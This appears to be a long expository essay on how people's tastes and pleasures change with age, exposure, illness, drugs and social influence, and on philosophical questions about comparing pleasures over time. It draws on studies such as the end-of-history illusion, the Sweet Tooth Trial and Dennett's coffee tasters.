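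Teenagers' ratings of actual treats don't show a steady decline in their preference for more sugar. Papantoni, Shearrer and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal Associations Between Taste Sensitivity, Taste Liking, Dietary Intake and BMI*, had 105 American adolescents rate four milkshakes from 0 to 20 once a year for four years, starting at ages 14 to 16. Two of the shakes had roughly three times as much sugar as the other two. On average, the teenagers rated the high-sugar pair higher by 1.8 points in the first year, 0.3 in the second, 1.6 in the third and 0.9 in the fourth. Some of them may have already gone through the change before the study began, since Petty and colleagues place it in mid-adolescence. Two levels of sugar are also too few to identify anyone's favourite level.

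The sweetness a person prefers also depends on the food. Drewnowski reports that 50 college women mildly disliked sugar water and, as a group, rated it highest at 8 percent sugar. The same women gave their highest ratings to cake icings that were 60 to 70 percent sugar.

*Determinants of Sweetness Preference*, a review that found nine studies of age, suggests that liking for sweetness follows a U- or J-shaped curve, falling after childhood and rising again in old age. However, the evidence for the rise comes from one study, in which elderly people liked more sugar in their iced tea than young adults did.

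### Fussy eating

Children's refusal of food has been easier to follow over time because parents can report it by questionnaire. *Nature and nurture in fussy eating from toddlerhood to early adolescence* (Nas, Herle and colleagues, 2024) uses six questions that parents of British twins born in 2007 answered up to five times as the children grew up. Scores run from 1 (never fussy) to 5 (always fussy).

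| Age | 16 months | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years | 13 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,854 | 2,666 | 2,098 | 703 | 970 |
| Average fussiness | 2.17 | 2.66 | 2.77 | 2.67 | 2.60 |

Fussiness rose by 0.60 points, a little less than one standard deviation, between 16 months and five years. It then fell by much less, so at 13 the children were still fussier on average than they had been as toddlers. The smooth curve that Nas and colleagues fitted peaks at seven rather than five. It is unclear from the data which age is right, because only a subsample took part at seven, and the families who remained at the later ages tended to be better off.

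Four of the six questions about fussiness concern reluctance to try new food, such as whether the child decides against a food without tasting it. A child who won't taste an olive hasn't found out whether olives are pleasant, so part of this trend is a change in how much children want to try foods rather than how much they like them.

The averages may combine children on very different paths. *Decoding Picky Eating in Children*, a 2025 review, cites a pooled estimate that about 22 percent of children are picky eaters, with a peak between the ages of two and six. According to *Beyond "It's Just a Phase"*, a 2026 review, many picky eaters gradually improve, while a smaller group stays picky into later childhood or adolescence. Nas and colleagues planned to group the twins by path, but their statistical models failed to reach a solution, so they fitted one average curve for all the twins.

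### Thrills, old songs and ordinary days

Steinberg, Albert and colleagues (2008), in *Age Differences in Sensation Seeking and Impulsivity*, tested 935 people aged 10 to 30 with questionnaires and computer tasks. Sensation seeking, the appetite for new and exciting experiences, rose between the ages of 10 and 15 and then levelled off or fell. Impulsivity declined steadily from 10 to 30, so poor self-control alone doesn't explain the peak in sensation seeking. Adolescents may want thrills more than adults do without enjoying each one more.

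Musical taste is a clear example of how the effects of age and generation can be confused. In *Some Exploratory Findings on the Development of Musical Tastes*, Holbrook and Schindler (1989) played excerpts from 28 hit songs, released between 1932 and 1986, to 108 people aged 16 to 86. Listeners tended to prefer songs that had been popular when they were about 24. The better explanation is that people keep their taste for the music of their youth, in which case today's students will still prefer today's songs when they are 70. Someone who compared only the oldest and youngest listeners might conclude instead that a taste for swing develops with age, because the oldest would prefer songs from the 1940s.

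This doesn't mean that people stop enjoying music, or even new music. Among the Swedish twins, who were between 37 and 64, Bignardi and colleagues found that the score for musical pleasure fell by only about 0.06 points per year of age, on a scale from 20 to 100. Age explained 0.1 percent of the variation. The twins answered only once, so this too compares people of different generations, but it is unlikely that a large effect of ageing was cancelled so exactly by an opposite effect of generation. The score covers pleasure in music generally, so it could stay constant even if people shifted from discovering new bands to replaying old ones.

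Ordinary experiences seem to provide a larger share of people's happiness later in life. *Happiness from Ordinary and Extraordinary Experiences* (Bhattacharjee and Mogilner, 2014) reports eight studies of experiences that people recalled, planned, imagined or posted on Facebook. Younger people got more happiness from extraordinary experiences, such as a rare trip, than from everyday ones. Older people got nearly as much from everyday experiences as from extraordinary ones. Bhattacharjee and Mogilner link this difference to how much time people feel they have left. The studies compared people of different ages rather than following the same people over time. Older people may also use a different standard when they rate the happiness an ordinary dinner gives them, in which case their ratings would differ even if they enjoyed the dinner no more than younger people do.

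### Do people expect their tastes to change?

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue in *The end of history illusion* that people at every age underestimate how likely their tastes are to change. Across six studies with more than 19,000 participants, people thought they had changed a lot in the past ten years but would change relatively little in the next ten.

Their third main study dealt with tastes. They recruited 7,130 adults aged 18 to 68, about 80 percent of them women, through the website of a French television programme about happiness. Everyone named their favourite kind of music, food and holiday, their favourite hobby and their best friend. A random half then said whether each had been the same ten years earlier, and the other half said whether each would be the same ten years later. They compared the predictions of people at one age with the reports of people ten years older,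 such as 30-year-olds looking ahead to 40 with 40-year-olds looking back to 30.

People predicted fewer changes than the older people reported. The gap was smaller at later ages but remained among those over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues chose these items because people should easily remember them, so the older group is less likely to have invented past changes.

Comparing a forecast to a memory in this way can make people appear to underestimate change even when they know the odds. Suppose everyone has a 40 percent chance of changing their favourite kind of music within ten years, and knows it. If they must predict either "same" or "different", they should all say "same", since that is more likely. Ten years later 40 percent will report a change, although nobody misjudged the odds.

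Participants answered on a four-point scale from "certainly the same" to "certainly different", which Quoidbach and colleagues reduced to two categories for clarity. On the original scale the gap was still statistically significant, but its reported coefficient was 0.06 rather than 0.19. Much of the apparent illusion about tastes may therefore come from reducing uncertain answers to yes or no.

The predictions and memories also covered different decades. In 2011, a 30-year-old was predicting changes up to 2021, while a 40-year-old was recalling changes since 2001. If new music or food became much easier to discover in one of those decades, tastes could change at different rates without anyone predicting or remembering incorrectly.

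In another study, Quoidbach and colleagues asked 170 American adults about concert tickets. Some named their current favourite band and said the most they would pay today to see it perform in ten years. Others named their favourite band from ten years ago and said the most they would pay to see it in the coming week. The first group offered $129 on average, 61 percent more than the second group's $80. If people's current favourite band will mean as little to them in ten years as their former favourite does now, $80 is the better estimate of what the future concert will be worth to them.

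This resembles the projection bias that leads a shopper who has just eaten to underestimate tomorrow's hunger, but over ten years. But the two concerts differ in other ways. The band someone loved ten years ago may have got worse, or the person may already have seen it several times. Participants also only stated prices and didn't buy tickets, and stated prices can shift with details that have little to do with pleasure.

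The evidence that people's predictions are wrong, and not just their memories, comes mainly from studying personality. Quoidbach and colleagues compared their French participants with 3,808 adults in Midlife in the United States, a long-running survey that had measured personality twice, about ten years apart. Agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. The French participants' current personalities agreed with their remembered ones at 0.51, but with their predicted ones at 0.65. People seemed to remember about the right amount of change and predict too little.

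### Average change and individual change

In *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (2019), Harris and Busseri used the same American survey to compare people's predictions with what later happened to them. They followed 2,390 adults through three waves, roughly nine years apart. Participants rated their lives from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible), and said what rating they expected in ten years.

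Average satisfaction hardly changed across the three waves, at 7.91, 7.98 and 7.94. In the second wave, people expected their satisfaction to rise to an average of 8.20, a larger change than they went on to experience. Younger and middle-aged adults overestimated their future satisfaction, while older adults underestimated it. Harris and Busseri concluded that most people either predicted accurately or expected too much change.

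In *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied that individuals' life satisfaction can change even when the average is stable. For example, three imaginary people might rate their lives in 2009, predict their ratings for 2019, and then rate their lives again in 2019.

| | 2009 | Predicted for 2019 | Actual in 2019 | Predicted change | Actual change |
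|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 7 | 8 | +3 | +4 |
| Ben | 8 | 8 | 5 | 0 | −3 |
| Carla | 7 | 7 | 6 | 0 | −1 |
| Average | 6.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 | +1 | 0 |

All three people changed by more than they predicted. If we ignore direction, the average predicted change is (3 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 1 point and the average actual change is (4 + 3 + 1) / 3, or about 2.7 points. The bottom row suggests that they expected too much change, since they predicted an average rise of one point and the average stayed the same, but it stayed the same only because the rises and falls cancelled out.

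Average liking for a food could also stay the same with age even if individual people's tastes changed a lot. If Anna came to like curry three points more and Ben three points less, their average would not change.

Harris and Busseri also counted individuals. They found that 37.7 percent of people predicted the size of their change accurately, 26.4 percent predicted too much change and 35.9 percent too little. Predicting too little was therefore the more common mistake, although 64 percent of people were either accurate or predicted too much.

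In their own analysis of the survey's 3,909 participants, Quoidbach and colleagues found that people's satisfaction changed, whether up or down, by 0.15 points more on a scale from 0 to 10 than they had predicted. The difference was statistically very clear but small. It appeared between the early forties and early seventies. The few participants over 75 seemed to expect too much change.

Random error in people's answers could produce a gap of that size. If Carla's satisfaction never changes but she rates it 7 in one survey and 8 in another nine years later, researchers will record a change of one point. Her prediction is less affected by this error, because she makes it in the same sitting as her first rating and can repeat the number. If the errors on two occasions are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the two answers will differ on average by 2s / √π, or about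 1.13 × s, even when nothing has changed. A standard deviation of half a point would therefore create about 0.56 points of false change in stable people, nearly four times the gap in the survey. The same errors would add less for people who really had changed, but neither analysis separates the two groups.

Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, give a further reason to suspect noise. They followed 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months, and compared predicted, measured and remembered change in personality, values and, for the graduating students, performance on a quiz. On average, people predicted 0.72 standard deviations less change than the researchers later measured, and remembered 0.51 standard deviations less. Noise in the measured change would produce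 both results.

Only one of the six measures, a ten-item personality questionnaire, did not follow this pattern. In a separate sample, its retest correlation over two weeks was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for a five-item questionnaire that did follow it. This is what we would expect if noise caused the pattern, though one exception is weak evidence. Noise may not fully explain the pattern, because the students' mistakes also tended in one direction. In the first group, students whose personality scores fell over the year had predicted a rise of 3.6 points out of 100, but their scores fell by 12.3 points on average.

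Neither of these follow-up studies measured tastes. Molouki and colleagues left them out because a new favourite band is neither an improvement nor a decline. Life satisfaction can stay the same while its sources change completely. Ben could rate his life 7 at both 25 and 35, despite having given up rice for curry in between. To find out whether people underestimate changes in what they enjoy, researchers would have to ask them to make predictions about particular pleasures and say how sure they are, then ask the same people about those pleasures ten years later.

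## What makes a person come to enjoy, or stop enjoying, something?

Something besides getting older led Ben to enjoy hot curry. In the ten years between his two plates, he may have eaten chilli often enough to get used to it, come to connect it with good evenings, or picked up the taste from Anna. An infection that damaged his sense of smell could also have changed the flavour. Some of these causes change how much a person wants something, or how it tastes, but leave how much they like it largely unchanged.

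### Meeting the same thing again

Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, proposed that simply encountering something repeatedly makes people feel better about it. Part of his evidence was that common words tend to have more pleasant meanings than rare ones, but this could be because people prefer to talk about pleasant things. His experiments were more convincing. He showed people nonsense words, some once or twice and others up to 25 times, then asked them to guess how good each word's meaning was. They guessed better meanings for words they had seen more often. Guessing that a word means something nice is not the same as enjoying it, but later experimenters found the same effect when they asked people how much they liked things.

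One explanation is that people process familiar things more easily and mistake this ease for liking. *When twice is better than once* found that repetition increased liking only when other items came between the repetitions, perhaps because people don't mistake the ease for liking when they have just seen the item. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes another explanation, in which people come to like a new thing as they learn that it is harmless, then grow bored with it.

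Boredom would make liking rise and then fall, and this is the usual pattern for pictures and other visual material across 268 curves from 81 articles. The simplest curve with that shape is

liking after n exposures = a + bn − cn²,

which peaks at n = b / 2c. With the invented values b = 0.2 and c = 0.005, liking is highest after 20 exposures and back where it started after 40. These values are not far from what *Headlines win elections* reports, which is that about ten presentations reliably increase liking, while 30 or more can reverse the effect for some kinds of material.

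When experimenters ask people to rate something at every showing, the ratings often fall from the start. *Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) suggests that this repeated rating explains the difference from most studies of mere exposure, which ask for ratings only after all the showings.

The effect of exposure also seems to depend on how people feel about the thing at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours became more pleasant, but unpleasant and very pleasant ones did not change. If food works the same way, eating curry more often would not have been enough to make Ben like it, because he started out hating it.

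### Carrots before birth

A baby can become familiar with a flavour before it first eats solid food, because flavours from the mother's diet pass into the amniotic fluid, which the fetus swallows, and later into her milk. In *Prenatal and postnatal flavor learning by human infants*, Mennella and colleagues (2001) randomly assigned pregnant women to three groups. One drank carrot juice four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy, then water while breastfeeding. Another drank water during pregnancy and carrot juice in the first two months of breastfeeding. The third drank only water. Before the babies had eaten any solid food that tasted of carrot, the researchers filmed them eating cereal made with water and cereal made with carrot juice.

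Babies in both carrot groups made fewer negative faces at the carrot cereal than at the plain one, while the other babies reacted similarly to both. The mothers who had drunk the juice during pregnancy also thought their babies enjoyed the carrot cereal more, but they knew what they had drunk, so their ratings are weaker evidence than the faces. As with Berridge's rats, the faces suggest a change in liking. The evidence that the babies also wanted more carrot cereal is weaker, because the differences in how much they ate were not statistically significant.

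The effect may last for years. Reissland, Einbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Do Human Fetuses Form Long-Lasting Chemosensory Memories?*, followed children whose mothers had taken capsules of kale or carrot powder from the 36th week of pregnancy until birth. At about three, the children made fewer crying faces at the smell of the powder their mothers had taken than at the smell of the other. However, only 12 children took part at that age. The researchers also estimated a single effect of familiarity across all ages, so the newborn tests may account for some of the result.

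Exposure in early infancy can even lead babies to accept a flavour that most people find nasty. *You Are What You (First) Eat* describes an experiment in which babies got an unpalatable formula made from broken-down protein at different ages. Their response to its flavour depended on whether they had tried it before about four months of age.

### Six months of sweet or unsweet food

Health agencies advise people to eat fewer sweet things partly because they expect eating sweet food to make people like sweetness more. Čad, Mars and colleagues (2025) tested this with 180 Dutch adults in *The Sweet Tooth Trial*. For six months, they supplied about half of each person's food. Sweet items made up 7 percent of the supplied food for one group, 35 percent for another and 80 percent for the third. Before, during and after the six months, participants tasted three familiar and three unfamiliar foods,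 such as plain cake and elderflower custard, each at five levels of sweetness.

The trial found no effect on liking, sensation or wanting. The groups did not come to differ in how much they liked the different levels of sweetness, how sweet they rated the foods, or what share of sweet food they chose at a test breakfast. In all three groups, liking for the least sweet versions rose slightly over the study. Repeated tasting of the test foods may have caused that, which would be a small mere-exposure effect.

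Čad and colleagues had aimed for a gap of about 30 percentage points between the low and high groups in the share of energy from sweet food, but the reported shares were 14.3 and 27.0 percent, a gap of 12.7 points. The trial therefore provides little evidence about extreme diets, and it did not include children. Sweetener and soft-drink companies and trade bodies paid part of the cost, although an independent committee of scientists made the final decisions about the study. Only 9 percent of participants guessed what the study was about, so few can have adjusted their ratings to please the researchers.

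Most other trials had similar results. Čad and colleagues describe one in which three months of eating less sugar made foods taste sweeter to people but no more pleasant. They also cite two trials in which exposure did seem to shift preferences, but the test drinks closely resembled what people had been drinking. *Sugar-Sweetened Beverages and Childhood Obesity*, a 2026 review, reports that the amount of sweet food babies had between three and twelve months did not predict how much they liked sweetness.

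The carrot and sugar results are compatible if exposure teaches people to like particular flavours rather than a whole taste. *Obesogenic Programming Effects during Lactation* describes two trials in which babies who had tasted a vegetable flavour in breast milk later accepted that flavour more readily, but were no more willing to accept a new one. Salt may be an exception, since Čad and colleagues cite evidence that the saltiness people prefer rises and falls with the amount of salt in their diet.

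### One bad meal, and a burn that becomes pleasant

A single illness can make a person stop liking a food. For *Learned taste aversions in children receiving chemotherapy* (1978), Ilene Bernstein gave children with cancer an unusual maple-flavoured ice cream shortly before a treatment that causes nausea. A few weeks later she let them choose between eating the ice cream and playing a game. Only 21 percent chose the ice cream, compared with 67 and 73 percent in two groups that had not had the ice cream and the nauseating drugs together. The children knew, or in many cases were at least old enough to have learned, that the drugs caused their sickness, but this did not prevent the aversion.

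Nausea after eating a food seems especially likely to make a person dislike its taste. In *The special role of nausea in the acquisition of food dislikes by humans*, Pelchat and Rozin (1982) asked people about foods that had made them ill. Those who had felt nauseous usually came to find the taste unpleasant. Those who had developed hives or trouble breathing also avoided the food, but often still liked its taste. Two people may therefore both refuse prawns, one because she dislikes the taste and the other because she fears a reaction.

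Good consequences can build a liking in a similar way. Mice learn to seek out a flavour if sugar is delivered straight to their stomachs while they drink it, and even mice that cannot taste sweetness learn to prefer sugar. These findings are better evidence of a change in what the mice seek out than of a change in their pleasure.

A liking for chilli is harder to explain because chilli hurts. Capsaicin, the chemical that makes it hot, activates the nerves that detect burning heat. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, studied people in a Mexican village and students in the United States. Young children in the village disliked chilli, but most came to like it after years of eating small amounts in the family's food. The village's dogs and pigs ate leftovers containing chilli and did not come to prefer it, so exposure and a full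 stomach can't be the whole explanation. People who liked chilli had come to enjoy the burn, and were only slightly less sensitive to it than people who didn't like chilli.

Rozin later called this "benign masochism". The body reacts as though it were in danger, the person knows that it isn't, and the mismatch becomes fun, as it does on a roller coaster. He and his colleagues report that many chilli eaters like a burn just below the most they can bear. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show how people come to enjoy a burn they once disliked. Seeing others enjoy chilli may help, since village children watched older people they trusted eat it with pleasure, and pigs don't learn about food in quite the same way.

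### Other people's tastes

It is easy to show that people influence each other's choices. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to unknown songs and download the ones they wanted. When people could see how often others had downloaded each song, popular songs became even more popular, and different songs became hits in separate groups of listeners. Downloads show which songs people wanted, but they don't show whether people enjoyed those songs more.

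Ratings of liking also move towards other people's, but perhaps not for long. In *Conformity to the Opinions of Other People Lasts for No More Than 3 Days* (Huang, Kendrick and Yu, 2014), students rated faces, were told what a group had supposedly thought, and rated the faces again later. Their ratings had shifted towards the group's after one day and after three, but not after seven days or three months. Hearing one opinion of a stranger's face is a weak influence compared with ten years of dinners with the same person, so this doesn't rule out lasting effects.

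Other people might also drive someone away from a taste. If liking an obscure band is part of how Ben presents himself, the band becomes less useful to him when many other people discover it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Before They Were Cool*, looked for this effect in records from Last.fm, a service whose user profiles show everything the user plays. They found 78 occasions between 2007 and 2012 when the number of people discovering an artist at least tripled without a new release, often because a film or television series had used a song. They then tracked people who were already playing the artist before the surge and compared them with early fans of similar artists who had no such surge.

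| Over the next six months | Artist had a surge | Comparison artists |
|---|---|---|
| Active early fans who stopped playing the artist | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Lapsed early fans who came back | 29.6% | 25.0% |

The early fans tended to stay. In the six months before the surge, there was no such gap between the two sets of fans. Those who kept listening also gave a larger share of their plays to the song that had attracted the newcomers, and fans with unusual tastes were no more likely to stop listening than anyone else.

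Listening shows what people chose to play, which is closer to wanting than to liking. The change may also not be social, since hearing an old favourite in a film reminds a fan of it however many others are watching. Chen and colleagues favour renewed attention as the explanation. They mention a study in which readers' ratings of books fell after the books won prizes, but a prize brings in new readers with different tastes, so the average can fall even if no early admirer changes their mind.

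### Getting used to good and bad fortune

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of the pleasure or displeasure that a lasting change, such as a new house or a lost limb, first brings. People often expect such changes to affect their happiness for good. The most famous study of hedonic adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which also asked people how much they enjoyed ordinary things such as eating breakfast, hearing a joke or talking with a friend. All ratings ran from 0 to 5.

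| | 22 lottery winners | 22 comparison people | 29 people paralysed in accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness at present | 4.00 | 3.82 | 2.96 |
| Pleasure in everyday things | 3.33 | 3.82 | 3.48 |

The lottery winners were not clearly happier than the comparison group, and they took less pleasure in everyday things. Brickman and colleagues explain this partly by contrast, because breakfast seems less pleasant compared with the memory of winning a fortune, and partly by habituation to what the money buys. If they are right, a windfall can make a person enjoy some things less even though those things have not changed.

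The study is too weak to establish much of this. It had no ratings from before the win or the accident, and with 22 winners it could easily have missed a real gain in happiness. The paralysed participants rated their happiness 0.86 points below the comparison group, a large gap on a scale of 0 to 5, yet people often cite the study as showing that paralysed people end up as happy as everyone else.

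Better data have weakened the claim further. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Among players with the same chances of winning, who won was random, so comparing them is close to a true experiment. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effect on how happy they felt was smaller and less certain.

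*Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2007) used German and British surveys that followed the same people from year to year. Life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations when people became disabled, and recovered little afterwards. How far people adapt depends on the event. Similar surveys show that people adapt much more fully to marriage and to the death of a spouse, but little to unemployment.

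None of these later studies repeated the question about breakfast and jokes. They measured satisfaction with life as a whole, so the evidence on whether sudden wealth spoils small pleasures still comes mostly from the ratings of Brickman's 22 winners.

### When the nose or the appetite changes

Illness can take away a pleasure by changing the sensation. Most of what people call the taste of food is smell, so someone who loses their sense of smell can still tell sweet from salty but not strawberry from vanilla. Some people recovering from a viral infection such as COVID-19 develop parosmia, in which familiar smells become distorted and often disgusting. Parker, Kelly and Gane (2022) separated the smell of coffee into its components and had people with parosmia sniff them one at a time. The most common trigger was a sulphur compound that gives coffee much of its roasted smell. A coffee lover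 with parosmia may want coffee as much as before but find it disgusting when she smells it. She may still enjoy the same coffee if her sense of smell returns to normal.

Drugs that imitate the gut hormone GLP-1, such as semaglutide, seem to act mainly on wanting. In *Tirzepatide on ingestive behavior in adults with overweight or obesity* (Martin and colleagues, 2025), people took either a placebo or tirzepatide, which imitates GLP-1 and a second hormone. After three weeks, those on tirzepatide ate about 500 fewer kilocalories at a test lunch than those on the placebo, and reported less hunger and fewer cravings. The effect may extend beyond food. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (Hendershot and colleagues, 2025), 48 adults took semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Semaglutide reduced craving for alcohol and the amount people drank in a laboratory test,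 but did not clearly reduce the number of days they drank.

People who eat and crave less on these drugs may still get as much pleasure from each mouthful. The drugs also slow the emptying of the stomach and can cause nausea, so people may feel full sooner or even learn to dislike particular foods, as happens with chemotherapy. To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to measure how much people like a small taste of food when they are neither full nor sick.

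### Wanting more without liking more

The difference between how much people want something and how much they like it seems to be greatest in addiction. In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed the theory of incentive sensitisation. Each dose of an addictive drug releases dopamine in the circuits that make rewards and their cues attractive. In susceptible people, repeated doses sensitise these circuits, meaning that they react more strongly than before. The sight of a lighter or a certain street corner can then set off an intense urge. The liking circuits do not become sensitised, so the drug may give no more pleasure than it used to, and often gives less as tolerance develops. Because the sensitisation can last for years, the theory explains why people relapse long after withdrawal is over.

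Wyvell and Berridge (2001) gave rats repeated doses of amphetamine and later tested them without it. When a cue for sugar appeared, these rats worked harder for sugar than rats that had never had the drug. In related work from 2000, amphetamine delivered to the nucleus accumbens also made rats work harder for sugar when the cue appeared, but it did not increase the pleased faces they made when they tasted it.

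The human evidence comes partly from patients with Parkinson's disease, who take drugs that replace dopamine or imitate it (dopamine agonists). In a survey of 3,090 patients, Weintraub and colleagues (2010) found that 17.1 percent of those taking dopamine agonists had a problem such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating, compared with 6.9 percent of those not taking them. Evans and colleagues (2006) scanned a few patients who took their medication compulsively. The more dopamine a dose released in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, the more they wanted the drug, but their liking for it did not rise with dopamine release.

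Other findings fit the theory less well. Brain scans of people dependent on cocaine often show a weaker release of dopamine than in other people, although the theory seems to predict a stronger one. Robinson and Berridge reply that sensitisation shows itself mainly in the presence of drug cues, which a hospital scanner lacks. Dopamine may also matter to some human pleasures after all. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music*, Ferreri and colleagues (2019) gave 27 people a drug that raises dopamine, one that blocks some of its effects, and a placebo, on different days. People enjoyed music more on the first drug and less on the second. Much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipation, so wanting and liking may be harder to separate there than in rats tasting sugar.

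### A sudden taste for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years when surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at his nucleus accumbens. The stimulation relieved most of his symptoms. He had never cared much about music, though for decades he had liked the Beatles, some Dutch songs and, most of all, the Rolling Stones. About six months after the operation, he heard Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, without getting bored.

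When the batteries ran down or the stimulators went off by accident, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites. Repeated exposure can't explain a preference that came and went with the current, and there is no sign that his hearing changed. His own description suggests that he liked the songs more, since he said they made him feel even better than the treatment did, but buying every record suggests that he also wanted them more.

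The current may have changed his musical taste only indirectly, by putting him in a mood that Cash's music suited. It made him calm and confident enough to call himself "Mr. B. II", and he felt like the hero of a film when Cash was playing. Nobody tested him by switching the stimulators on and off without his knowledge, and the report relies largely on what he told his doctors. He may also have come to like Cash in particular partly by chance, because Cash happened to be on the radio.

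## Can pleasure be compared between people, or between a person's past and present?

When Ben says at 35 that curry tastes the way it always did but that he now likes it, he is comparing a present experience with one from ten years ago. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that anyone can do this reliably. In *Quining Qualia* (1988), he made his case with two imaginary coffee tasters, Chase and Sanborn, whose job at Maxwell House is to make sure the coffee tastes the same from year to year.

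Chase and Sanborn both loved the coffee when they joined about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says it tastes the same as it did, but he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says his standards haven't changed. He thinks something has gone wrong with his taste buds, or with some later stage of tasting, so the coffee no longer gives him the taste he loved and would still love.

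### What the coffee tasters can know

Either man could be wrong. The taste of the coffee may have changed for Chase too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same, in which case he is in the state that Sanborn describes. Sanborn's standards may have risen without his knowing it, so that he remembers the old coffee as better than it tasted to him then. Or the taste and the standards may both have changed a little for each man.

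Dennett argues that introspection can't settle the matter. Each man can notice only the combined result of how the coffee tastes to him and how he reacts to that taste. To separate the two, he has to compare today's taste with a remembered one, and the memory may have changed as well. Dennett makes the same point about colour. Suppose someone wakes up and is shocked to find that grass looks red. A malicious surgeon could have caused the same shock either by rewiring the optic nerve or by leaving vision alone and altering the memories the person uses to compare today's colours with yesterday's.

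Outside tests would help check both men's accounts. If Chase can't recognise a coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, his claim to recognise one after six years deserves little trust. If he does well and knows a lot about coffee, his claim that his taste has become more sophisticated is more believable. A fault near the start of the pathway from tongue to brain would support Sanborn's account.

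Dennett accepts that tests like these could detect a large change, but thinks they would fail when the change is small or when both factors have changed. Even complete knowledge of the brain might not be enough. Suppose surgery makes sugar taste salty to Chase, and he gradually adapts until he behaves normally again. Scientists then find that the adaptation took place in the step that compares tastes with memories. Sugar may taste sweet to him again, or it may still taste salty while he misremembers how it used to taste. Dennett sees no way to tell from the physiology which of these has happened.

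Dennett also thinks the question itself is unclear. Chase's wife tells him that adding the dislike changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker in another of Dennett's examples would agree with her, since he says he would never have kept drinking beer if it still tasted the way his first sip did. So whether the taste has stayed the same depends on whether liking it counts as part of the taste. Dennett, who loathed cauliflower, imagined taking a pill that made him enjoy it, and thought he would not be able to say whether the pill had changed the taste or only his reaction.

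He concluded that there are no qualia, by which he meant private, indescribable and intrinsic qualities of experience that a person knows directly. He did not deny that people have experiences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*, much of the apparent disagreement about qualia is therefore about what the word means. Many philosophers use it to mean only whatever makes one experience feel different from another, and a person can have qualia in that sense and still misremember them.

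Another reply is that Chase's inability to find out whether the taste has changed does not show that there is nothing to find out. It would show this if untestable claims were meaningless, as the logical positivists held in the 1930s, but few philosophers now believe that they are. The examples of the beer drinker and the pill suggest that the question is vague, not just hard to answer, so they do not depend on that principle. But Chase can make the question less vague by asking about bitterness or strength separately from how much he likes the coffee.

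The doubts about memory are also weaker when a change is sudden and large. After a viral infection, coffee may smell disgusting to people with parosmia. They are in something like Sanborn's position, and they don't need a faint memory of six years ago to know the smell is different. Ben's case is closer to Chase's. He can be fairly sure he used to leave his curry and now finishes it, but much less sure that the flavour has stayed the same.

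### A feeling or an attitude?

What the two men have lost depends partly on what pleasure is. On felt-quality theories, an experience is a pleasure because of how it feels, while on attitude theories it is a pleasure because the person has a favourable attitude to it, such as liking it or wanting it to continue. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Fred Feldman even holds that feeling is not an essential part of pleasure.

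An attitude theorist can easily accept Chase's story, because his sensations could be unchanged while his attitude to them has reversed. Sanborn still has his old attitude to the old taste, but the coffee no longer produces that taste for him.

On a felt-quality theory, Chase can't have lost the pleasure unless drinking the coffee feels different, so his wife is right about the experience as a whole. He may still be right about the flavour if the pleasantness was a separate feeling that used to come with it. Bramble (2013) defends such a theory in *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, arguing that every pleasant experience contains a distinctive kind of feeling. Sanborn's case is simpler because the taste he now experiences doesn't feel good in the way the old one did.

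The usual objection to felt-quality theories is that pleasures seem to have no feeling in common. A warm bath, a joke and a close game of tennis can all be pleasant, yet many philosophers have looked for a feeling they share and failed to find one. Attitude theorists don't need one, because they can say that what the bath and the joke have in common is that the person favours both.

Pallies and Dietz, in *The Dilemma for Attitude Theories of Pleasure*, argue that this advantage comes with a serious problem. They imagine Amy, who has a wonderful day at an amusement park, and Twin Amy, whose day feels exactly the same. If a favourable attitude is just a disposition to try to continue an experience, with no feeling of its own, then Twin Amy could lack that disposition, or even be disposed to end every experience that Amy wants to prolong. Her day would then count as miserable, although it feels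 exactly like Amy's. Pallies and Dietz find this impossible to make sense of.

An attitude theorist can avoid the problem by saying that favouring something always comes with certain feelings. But then every pleasure involves those feelings, and the theorist has to explain why the bath and the joke seem to have none in common, a problem that only the rival theory was supposed to face.

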